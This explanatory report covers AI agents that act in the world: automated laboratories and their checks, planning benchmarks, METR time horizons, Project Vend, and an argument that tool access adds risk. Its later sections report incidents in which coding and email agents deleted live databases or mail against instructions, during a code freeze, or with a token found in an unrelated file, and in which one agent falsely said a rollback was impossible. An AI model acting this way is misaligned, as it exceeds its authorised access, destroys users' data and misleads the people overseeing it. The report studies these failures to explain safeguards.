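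AutoDNA divides the work between several agents. One plans the experiment, while others search the literature, check which chemicals are in stock and suggest improvements. A programming agent reads the instruments' manuals and describes what each machine can do as a set of "atomic services", which the model uses as tools. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has one service for setting the temperature and another for starting. Without these services, the programming agent wrote only vague outlines that no machine could run.

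In one demonstration of AutoDNA, the user asked for a test for a particular stretch of DNA. The programming agent added a step missing from the plan, closing the tubes during heating, which stops the liquid from evaporating. It also detected that its own code lacked a step to put one of the liquids into the wells. Without that step, the machines would have heated and measured empty wells. AutoDNA and a person working by hand agreed on which of eight samples were positive.

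Another task was to improve a method that builds DNA one letter at a time. Over several rounds, the agents changed a washing liquid, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of some ingredients. The success rate for each added letter rose from 93% to about 98%. This small increase matters because a strand is complete only if every letter is added successfully. At 93% per letter, only about 56% of eight-letter strands would be complete, compared with 85% at 98%. The agents then tried to speed up the process but stopped when the yield fell.

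The published version also includes a cancer test and data storage. The Ukrainian site Internetua reports that AutoDNA detected the KRAS G13D mutation in a DNA sample, matching an earlier clinical test. It also stored the sentence "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change" in DNA and read it back. 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, reports that writing and reading took 11,382 hardware operations in total and recovered the information exactly. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) adds that running several protocols at once made the work 3.2 times as fast.

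These tasks had known answers or established methods to compare against, so they are good tests of whether the laboratory works but weaker evidence that it can discover anything. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that none of the demonstrations involved cells or animals. People also built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

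### Looking and acting

An agent that can operate machines needs some limit on what it does without asking. One simple approach is to sort its tools by whether they change anything. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) did this for an agent that works with EOS, a program for running automated laboratories. The agent can use more than 40 tools through the Model Context Protocol.

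The agent can look up an instrument's status, read a protocol or search past results with read-only tools, which run automatically. Tools that change the state of the laboratory, such as those that start an experiment or send a command to a device, need the user's approval. The agent can therefore investigate why a run has stopped without interrupting anyone, but it has to ask before restarting the run.

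Every action that changes something requires the same approval, whether it is as safe as rinsing a beaker or as dangerous as heating a flammable solvent. The agent can also submit a whole optimization campaign, in which a statistical program chooses one run after another, so a single approval may cover many experiments that the user hasn't seen.

EOS also has a validation engine, which checks that the devices in a protocol exist, that no steps depend on each other in a circle, and that the settings are within their limits. If it finds errors, it returns them all together and the agent tries again. In tests on simulated laboratories, the agent produced a correct protocol on the first attempt in 63 of 65 trials.

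One of the two failures was a missing line of code. In the other, the protocol mixed colours without first fetching a beaker. Even if every device in that protocol existed and every setting was within its limits, a robot following it in a real laboratory might pour dye onto the bench.

### A digital copy of the bench

Software must track the objects in the laboratory to catch a mistake like the missing beaker. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, October 2026) describes VERID, a Google system that does this with a digital twin. The twin is a continuously updated copy of the workbench that records where each item is, how much liquid each well contains and how many tips remain.

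Before the robot runs a set of instructions, VERID runs them on a copy of the twin. It rejects instructions that would overfill a well, draw air from an empty one, pipette into a plate with its lid on or crash into something. In one case, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so VERID rejected the move. The agent switched to mixing with seven tips.

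That prevented a collision but caused a measurement error. The seven mixing tips picked up a film of concentrated dye on their inner walls, which later washed into the samples. The eighth tip had stayed dry, so its samples contained less dye and it appeared faulty. To find the cause, the agent left the first tip dry instead of the eighth. The apparent fault moved to the first tip, which meant that the other seven were delivering about 40% too much dye. VERID hadn't caught this beforehand because its model of the bench didn't include liquid clinging to the inside of a tip.

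Another test was a dilution series like the one described earlier. Each step should have halved the concentration, but for most of the dyes the concentration fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. At that rate, the dye would be about 25 times too concentrated after ten steps. The agent suspected poor mixing, which was partly right. A person watching a side-view video saw that the pipette tips were touching the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled, and that this was blocking some of the tips. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changed how it mixed, the factor was between 1.92 and 1.99.

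The twin also helps after a breakdown. When communication failed while the robot was working on the last of four dyes, the agent could continue from there because VERID still had a record of the first three.

In a third test, agents had to use a camera and a limited supply of pipette tips to identify unknown mixtures of dyes. One agent made its estimates worse by running more experiments, because it added so much dye that the camera could no longer distinguish the colours. It worked this out and wrote down limits for its successor, which scored 58 on a new set of mixtures, compared with 307 for the first agent (lower is better). But in a parallel test where agents had only one round of experiments, the score worsened from 142 to 162 despite the notes. There were too few runs to tell how much such notes usually help.

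All of these tests used food colouring and water, which are cheap materials for studying pipetting. The tests therefore don't show how well VERID would prevent a dangerous chemical reaction, even though its checks include rules about which chemicals are safe to combine. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) goes further by having one agent build the digital twin and another use it to generate the safety rules that every physical command must pass. However, if the twin is wrong about the size of a trough, the rules may be wrong in the same way.

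### When the experiment runs correctly and the answer is wrong

Physical failures include collisions, wrong volumes and contamination. A scientific failure can happen even if the robots do everything correctly. The experiment may give the same result whether or not the hypothesis is true, or people may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

In Google's companion study, *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), for example, agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a particular protein. One target was myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. In each round, the researchers mixed about 1,000 DNA strands with magnetic beads carrying the protein, pulled out the beads and sequenced the DNA that came with them.

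In the agents' second round, the share of strands that became at least twice as common after this process rose from 6.5% to 12.4%, an apparent improvement. But a strand can also stick to the bead itself or to almost any protein, so the study included bare beads and other proteins as controls. Of the 89 strands in the comparison that bound to something, 72 were not specific to the intended target. After correction for the beads, the success rate among new designs for myoglobin had fallen from 10.2% to 3.7%.

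An agent found the reason in the data without human help. Nearly all of the unspecific strands folded into the same type of four-stranded structure, which the agents had been using heavily. In the third round, the agents mostly switched to other structures, and the success rate rose to 33.5%. Without the controls, they would have had little reason to look for a problem and might have made even more of the unspecific strands.

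A third round in the laboratory would be hard to replace with the computational scores that Cutts and colleagues tested on the myoglobin strands. Ten of the twelve did about as well as guessing or worse. The other two were useful, but they measured how well a strand folds and took no account of the protein it was supposed to bind.

A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, shows how interpretation can go wrong. In 2023, its developers reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists argued that the X-ray measurements didn't support the claim, and that many of the products were probably known compounds or disordered versions of them. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the claims were later corrected. Collision detectors and volume checks would not have caught the mistake, because the robots had made real powders.

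### Which checks catch which failures

A check before the experiment can only use the information its software contains. VERID's twin includes the dimensions of a trough, so it can predict a collision. Neither the twin nor the validation software at Ginkgo can determine whether the answer will be useful. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) also warns of silent failures, such as gradual instrument drift and mixed-up samples, which can ruin a sound plan without an error message.

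| Failure | Best check before the run | Best check during or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Simulation with exact dimensions | Force sensors and video |
| Overfilled or empty well | Running count of each volume | Liquid-level or pressure sensors |
| Wrong amount delivered | Trial run with dye | Samples of known concentration |
| Contamination | Rules against reusing tips | Blank wells that should give no signal |
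| Mixed-up samples | Barcodes | Known samples in known positions |
| Uninformative experiment | Expert review of the design | Positive and negative controls |
| Wrong interpretation | Criteria for success set in advance | Independent analysis and a repeat experiment |

Repeating a measurement reduces random error but does not correct a consistent one. If a tip always touches the bottom of the well, ten repetitions will give much the same wrong answer. The agent with the apparently faulty tip found the cause by changing which tip stayed dry, since repeating the original experiment would only have shown the same fault again.

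Review by another model also can't replace controls. In the first three rounds at Ginkgo, a language model playing a senior scientist scored GPT-5's designs. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and the team couldn't establish that high scores predicted better results.

### The work that people still do

In all of these laboratories, people choose the goal, decide which results matter, and do much of the physical work. The GPT-5 study's contribution list names eight people who prepared lysate, eight who loaded supplies or did manual experiments, and six who monitored the laboratory remotely. Some of these jobs were probably small, but the loop could not have run without them.

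Google's system needs supervision too. Google calls it a research prototype, and scientists still review the DNA sequences, check the protocols and watch the robots (张, 2026, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*).

Some of this work will be easier to hand over to a model than the rest. AutoDNA's agents already write the kind of instrument code that Ginkgo's employees wrote by hand. But someone still has to be there in person to prepare a good batch of lysate or free a jammed robot arm, so a laboratory that runs all night may need staff on site overnight.

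## Planning: choosing and ordering steps toward a goal

A plan is a list of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In the formal version that computer scientists use, a state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds at the end.

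An action a can happen in state s if s contains all of the action's preconditions, pre(a) ⊆ s. The action produces the new state (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), where del(a) is the set of facts it makes false and add(a) is the set it makes true. A program checks a plan by applying this rule to each action in turn, then testing whether the final state contains the goal.

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges lettered blocks. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists its four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can't take a block that has another on top of it. Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A valid plan is to unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B.

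The order of the moves matters. If the hand moves C to the table and then puts A on B, half of the goal is done, but B can't move onto C because A is on top of it. If the hand starts by putting B on C, the other half is done, but A is at the bottom of the pile. Either way, the hand has to undo a move before it can finish.

### From a proposed plan to a finished job

Proposing, checking, carrying out and revising a plan are separate jobs that different parts of a system can do. Suppose a model proposes a trip with a train on Thursday, two nights in a hotel and a dinner with a client. A program can check that the train arrives before the dinner. The host then carries out the plan by booking each part. If the railway cancels the train after the host has paid for the hotel, the revised plan has to account for the two nights already paid for in that city.

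A plan can pass its check and still fail, as happened when the mixing step spoiled some samples after passing a check in Google's digital twin. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, therefore argue that in judging an agent, a plausible plan now matters less than whether the whole system can carry out the work over time, stay within the user's intentions and leave a record that people can use to recover from failures.

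### Planning ahead or one step at a time

An agent can write the whole plan before it acts, or it can choose each step as it goes. ChemCrow chose each step as it went, using a format called ReAct. Reflexion, another early method, adds written notes about failed attempts, which the model reads before it tries again.

Planning ahead works well in Blocksworld because the starting state is fully known and every action has a predictable effect. It also lets a person inspect the plan before any step is carried out. But an assistant moving a meeting doesn't know when the guests are free until it checks, so a complete plan made beforehand would rely on guesses. Choosing one step at a time avoids the guesses but risks the Blocksworld mistake, in which a step that looks like progress blocks a later one.

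Many agents combine the two. A coding agent may write a list of tasks, work through the first few and rewrite the rest when a test fails. How far ahead an agent should plan depends on how much it knows and how serious a wrong step would be. For example, an agent that hasn't checked the trains risks more by booking a non-refundable hotel than a refundable one.

### Whether language models can plan

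Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University made the best-known case that language models cannot plan. They built PlanBench, a set of tests that includes Blocksworld problems and lets software check every answer. In a 2023 study, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues found that GPT-4, then the best model, produced valid plans for about 12% of problems on average across the domains they tested.

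They also made a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but gives the actions and facts misleading names. The new names make no difference to an ordinary planning program, but GPT-4 solved almost none of these problems. Kambhampati concluded that the models relied on familiar words to retrieve something like the plans in their training data.

Kambhampati's group proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a model generates candidate plans and external checkers test them. If a plan fails, the checker returns the reason and the model tries again. With feedback from VAL, a standard program for validating plans, GPT-4 solved 82% of a sample of 50 ordinary Blocksworld problems, but only 10% of a sample with misleading names. GPT-4 was a poor substitute for VAL because it often approved its own invalid plans.

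OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first sign of a change. It generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The same group found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. PlanBench was becoming too easy, since its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems, some with up to 477 blocks. They wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and gave the models no tools. They ran the same tasks on classical planners, programs written specifically to search for plans, with half an hour for each task. To see how much the models depended on familiar words, they also replaced every name with a random string.

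| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognised a puzzle despite the random names. It consistently identified four of the eight domains, so memories of similar problems might have helped it there. But after the renaming, it failed 7 of the 104 tasks it had previously solved in those domains, and 7 of the 141 it had solved in the domains it never recognised. If recognition explained its success, it should have failed far more tasks in the unrecognised domains.

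The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date, at least for problems with complete written rules. However, Gemini solved only 16 of the 45 Rovers tasks, which involve planetary exploration, while LAMA solved 34. The classical planners typically need seconds on one processor core, whereas the models need large clusters of specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement, which is reliable but can waste many moves.

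The proposal to use external checkers has held up better than the claim that prompted it. A language model can return an invalid plan that looks as good as a valid one, and Corrêa and colleagues needed VAL to tell them apart. Formal tools still improve some models' results. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests a system that turns a request into a formal planning problem. With it, GPT-5.4 solved every task in three of four PlanBench sets and more than 90% in the fourth, much better than it did alone. But Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% with or without it.

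### How small errors add up

Long plans are fragile because every step can fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the system catches and repairs nine in ten errors, only one step in a thousand still fails, and the chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

| Steps | 99% reliable | 99% reliable, nine in ten errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
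| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

A small increase in reliability per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that increases to about 693 steps.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, so that each step carries the same risk whatever happened before. Real errors tend to cluster. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, gives some evidence of this. METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent, even chance of success, all six of the runs METR normally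 does per task would succeed on only about one task in 64.

The simple estimate can be too pessimistic when errors cluster in some of the jobs. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its 100-step jobs and errs on 2% of the steps in the other half. Its average reliability per step is still 99%, but it finishes 57% of the jobs instead of the estimated 37%. Rerunning a failed job would succeed only 13% of the time, though, because all the failures come from the harder half.

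A model may also become less reliable as old results fill its context, so a success rate measured on short tasks would overstate its chances on long ones. Repairs can fail together too. If a model books a trip for the wrong week because it misread the request, a second copy given the same request may approve all the bookings. A program that compares the dates with the client's calendar is more likely to catch the mistake.

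### What happens on long tasks

METR measures the length of task an agent can handle by how long the task takes people. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks, records their times, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to those times. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish faster than people.

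*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that its successor, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The second estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to challenge the newer model.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original work found a doubling time of seven months.

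The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

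METR's original tasks have precise instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. The models did worse on the new tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

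OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports how well the company's agents perform research tasks that its staff give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

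The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the increase may come from people learning what to delegate. Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

These rates are much lower than METR's horizons might suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed among its own staff, both at 80% success. Naam estimated the METR figures from other benchmark scores, so the exact ratio is doubtful. We should still expect a large gap, because a researcher's request often depends on earlier conversations and on code that only the team knows. METR compares its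 tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer, who would also lack that background.

OpenAI's researchers also seldom used the company's agents for high-level planning between January and August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This may reflect what people chose to delegate as much as what the agents could do. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

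### Running a shop with real money

In spring 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and send messages to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

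Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. The largest loss came after an employee asked for a tungsten cube and others joined in. Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also turned down an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online.

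Many of Claudius's individual steps were reasonable, but it didn't connect them to the goal of making a profit. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced a sensible plan to end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the team used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The team gave Claudius a customer database, better web search and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. They also made it follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. Two more agents joined, one to sell custom merchandise and one to act as chief executive. The business opened in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

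Anthropic doubts that the chief executive deserves much of the credit. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The procedures probably helped more, because they required Claudius to know what an item cost before quoting a price. Since the models, tools and rules all changed, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

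The improvement also depended on the customers. When The Wall Street Journal hosted a version of the shop in its newsroom, journalists talked the agents into giving away most of the stock, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in the red. Models have improved greatly since then, but a shop will still lose money if its manager treats each customer's request as a new goal.

### When the goal leaves something out

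A valid plan only has to reach the goal as someone stated it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to keep Friday free, and it cancels everything in the calendar, including a hospital appointment that took four months to get. The plan is valid because every action was possible and Friday is now free, but the user would have rejected it.

The formal definition permits such plans because an action may change any fact that the goal doesn't mention. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a system that optimises only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extremes. An agent looking for the cheapest flight may find one that leaves at 4 a.m. and includes a 14-hour wait, because nothing in the request counts against early departures or long waits.

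Project Vend had a case of this too. An employee suggested a contract to buy a lot of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and the chief executive agent both liked the idea, which would have protected the shop against rising prices. Another employee then pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans trading in onion futures. Nobody had listed obeying that law among the shop's goals, and few people would have thought to.

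More capable models still have trouble with unstated or subtle requirements. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on, an error that can lead an agent to plan efficiently toward a result nobody wanted.

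An external checker can't make up for an incomplete goal by itself, because it tests the plan against that same goal. A user can add rules, such as "never cancel medical appointments", but can't foresee every case. Showing the user the whole plan before carrying it out can help, since people often recognise a bad plan they wouldn't have thought to forbid. This works better when the plan is short, because users are more likely to skim a plan with 100 steps.

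The agent can also ask the user, but too many questions would defeat the purpose of delegating. It needs to judge which facts the user probably cares about and how hard each change would be to reverse. To free up Friday, a good assistant would move the weekly status call without asking but check with the user before moving the hospital appointment.

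## Does the power to act add risks? The argument and its objections

An assistant that misreads a user's goal does little damage while its plan is still text. If it proposes to free up Friday by cancelling a hospital appointment, the user can say no, but if it can change the calendar without asking, the appointment may be gone before the user finds out.

The argument that the power to act adds risk has four premises:

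1. A person who must carry out a model's advice can decline it.
2. A connected model's output can take effect without that person.
3. Models make errors and misread goals, and some people misuse them.
4. Some effects are permanent, or come faster than anyone can correct them.

It follows that the same model carries more risk when it has more power to act, unless the safeguards grow too. This conclusion applies only to comparisons of a model with itself, so a bad model that only chats could still be more dangerous than a good one with access to a calendar. The extra risk may also be worth taking.

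OpenAI accepted much of this from the start. Its original announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), states that connecting models to tools "introduces new opportunities as well as significant new risks". The opportunities included access to recent information and references that users could check. The risks included help for fraudsters and "mistaken or misaligned actions taken by the model in new domains". OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and spam. Its first browsing plugin could therefore fetch web pages but not submit forms, and its code interpreter had no internet access.

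Some critics thought OpenAI shouldn't have released plugins at all. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* objected that plugins would give future autonomous systems "easy access to the real world". It also blamed competition, since Anthropic connected its own model to over 5,000 apps about a week later.

### One model, three sets of tools

Suppose a landlord emails a tenant an offer to renew the lease at a higher rent, then writes again to withdraw the increase. The tenant asks a model to "sort out the lease".

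In the chat-only case, the tenant pastes in the first email but forgets the second. The model drafts an acceptance at the higher rent. The draft is wrong, but it has no effect unless the tenant sends it.

If the model can read the mailbox, it can find both emails and is less likely to make this mistake. But this access creates a new privacy risk, because the mailbox may also contain medical results. OpenAI made the same distinction in 2023, when it said that a plugin for retrieving documents had no external effects and that its main risk was "data authorization and privacy".

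If the model can also send mail, it might accept the lower rent when the tenant wanted to move out. The landlord would receive the acceptance within seconds and might hold the tenant to it. In a chat window, the same misunderstanding would have taken the tenant a minute to correct. According to Stein, the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misaligned behaviour, but its tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful actions.

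So more access doesn't raise every risk. A system that can read the mailbox is less likely to make one kind of error, though the errors it still makes can do more harm if it can also send mail.

### When a person follows bad advice

One objection to the first premise is that text alone can do harm. The AI Incident Database has a case report of a man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that the 60-year-old arrived in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning. His symptoms improved over a three-week hospital stay.

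ChatGPT needed no tools to contribute to this harm. The man bought the bromide himself and could have stopped taking it on any day of those three months. A shopping tool would have saved him a little effort, but he would still have had to take the bromide. The case shows that a model without tools carries real risk, but it doesn't show that tools add no further risk.

A case at Meta in March 2026 is harder to classify. An engineer used an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer on the company forum without authorisation, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. An employee followed the advice and exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorised staff for about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said it had found no misuse of user data. The agent's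 only unauthorised act was to post text, and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* makes clear that the person who exposed the data could have declined to follow the advice.

People may also approve things without reading them. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer says colleagues rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". But the same article gives an example of review working. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code review software, described AI-written code that looked valid but would have crashed the company's database if released.

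Reading an agent's messages isn't enough if the reader doesn't know what will happen next. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes using Claude Code in February 2026 to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud equipment according to a record of what already exists. That record was on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of everything. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

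Grigorev then copied in the old record for comparison. The agent replaced the current record with it and said that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev found this logical and let the command run. But the old record listed a live platform for online courses, so the command deleted the platform's servers, its automatic backups and a database with two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy and restored the database 24 hours later.

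Earlier, the agent had advised keeping the new website separate from the course platform, but Grigorev declined, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. People can reject good advice as well as bad. The first premise is still true, but how much protection the power to refuse advice provides depends on whether the person understands the proposal.

### When the output takes effect by itself

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a code freeze, meaning nobody was supposed to change the live system. But the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's own documentation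 described the rollback feature, according to The Stack.

When asked what had happened, the agent generated an apology stating that it had panicked. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the model generated the apology in the same way as its false statement about the rollback, and neither is a record of its internal processing. The freeze left the agent able to delete the database, which is more useful to know. Replit's chief executive responded by announcing automatic separation of development and live databases and a planning-only mode for the agent.

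In another case, the agent had a narrower job. In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When its credentials didn't work, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took about nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane.

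Railway, which hosted the database, restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, but the disruption had lasted about 30 hours. The token allowed any action in the account, and the command used an old route that skipped Railway's usual delay before deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to more kinds of deletion.

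Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, ran something close to the mailbox test in February 2026. Yue told an agent built on OpenClaw, a program for running agents on one's own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for approval. Goldman (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger and filled the model's context, so the software condensed the earlier conversation. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue explains that condensing it removed the instruction to wait.

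The agent began deleting mail in bulk. Yue sent "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from a phone, but the deletions continued until Yue ran to the computer. At least some of the mail was probably recoverable, because the agent referred to moving mail to the trash in its notes on its commands.

Lemkin and Yue had both told their agents not to act, but the agents still had the tools to do so. An instruction in the model's context can get lost, or the model may not follow it. If Yue's agent had only had permission to read mail, it could not have deleted a message even if it had lost every instruction.

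### What people got back

Lemkin, Grigorev and PocketOS recovered their data because in each case the agent hadn't destroyed every copy. But the Russian site SecurityLab reported that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

In October, the makers of the Swedish edition of the television competition *The Challenge* lost the edited season weeks before its release. The backup system had also failed, so they had to re-edit the whole season from the raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. People who spoke to the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent with access to the production server. The broadcaster TV4 blamed "the human factor". Both explanations could be right, since someone must have given the agent its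 access.

Amazon's outages led to a similar dispute. Nolan reports that internal documents first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI and that a user's error caused it. Companies have reasons to blame a person instead of a product they sell, and a customer who gave an agent too much access has reasons to blame the product.

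These cases show that every step of the argument can happen in practice, including with recent models and experienced users. They don't show how often agents cause accidents, because people post about a deleted database but rarely about the many tasks that go normally.

They may also make recovery look easier than it usually is, because databases are especially easy to copy. Nobody can restore a sent email or a spoiled chemical sample from a backup. In the Meta case, the company could restrict access to the data again, but it couldn't make anyone forget what they had seen.

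### Fewer errors and more consequences

Another objection is that tools make models more accurate. A model that can look up a flight time doesn't have to guess it, and one that runs a calculation is less likely to get it wrong. OpenAI made this argument in 2023, and it is largely correct, so the third premise may become weaker while the second becomes stronger.

The number of errors that take effect is roughly *n* × *p* × *m*, where *n* is the number of tasks, *p* is the share that the model gets wrong, and *m* is the share of errors that no check catches. Suppose a model without tools gets 5% of 1,000 tasks wrong and its users catch 80% of the errors, so 10 take effect. With tools, the same model gets only 2% wrong, but it acts without a check, so 20 errors take effect. If users had caught only half of the errors, 25 would have taken effect without tools, and the model with tools would have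 been safer.

The calculation leaves out how bad each error is, which also tends to increase with the power to act. It supports giving models tools that read information, because these reduce errors and leave the user to decide whether to act. For example, a model can check a flight time without being able to buy the ticket. The calculation gives less support to tools that send messages, make payments or delete files.

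### How agents differ from older software

Ordinary software has acted without supervision for decades and has caused disasters. In August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and cost the company more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The second and fourth premises don't depend on AI, so anyone who accepts automatic trading has already accepted some of this risk.

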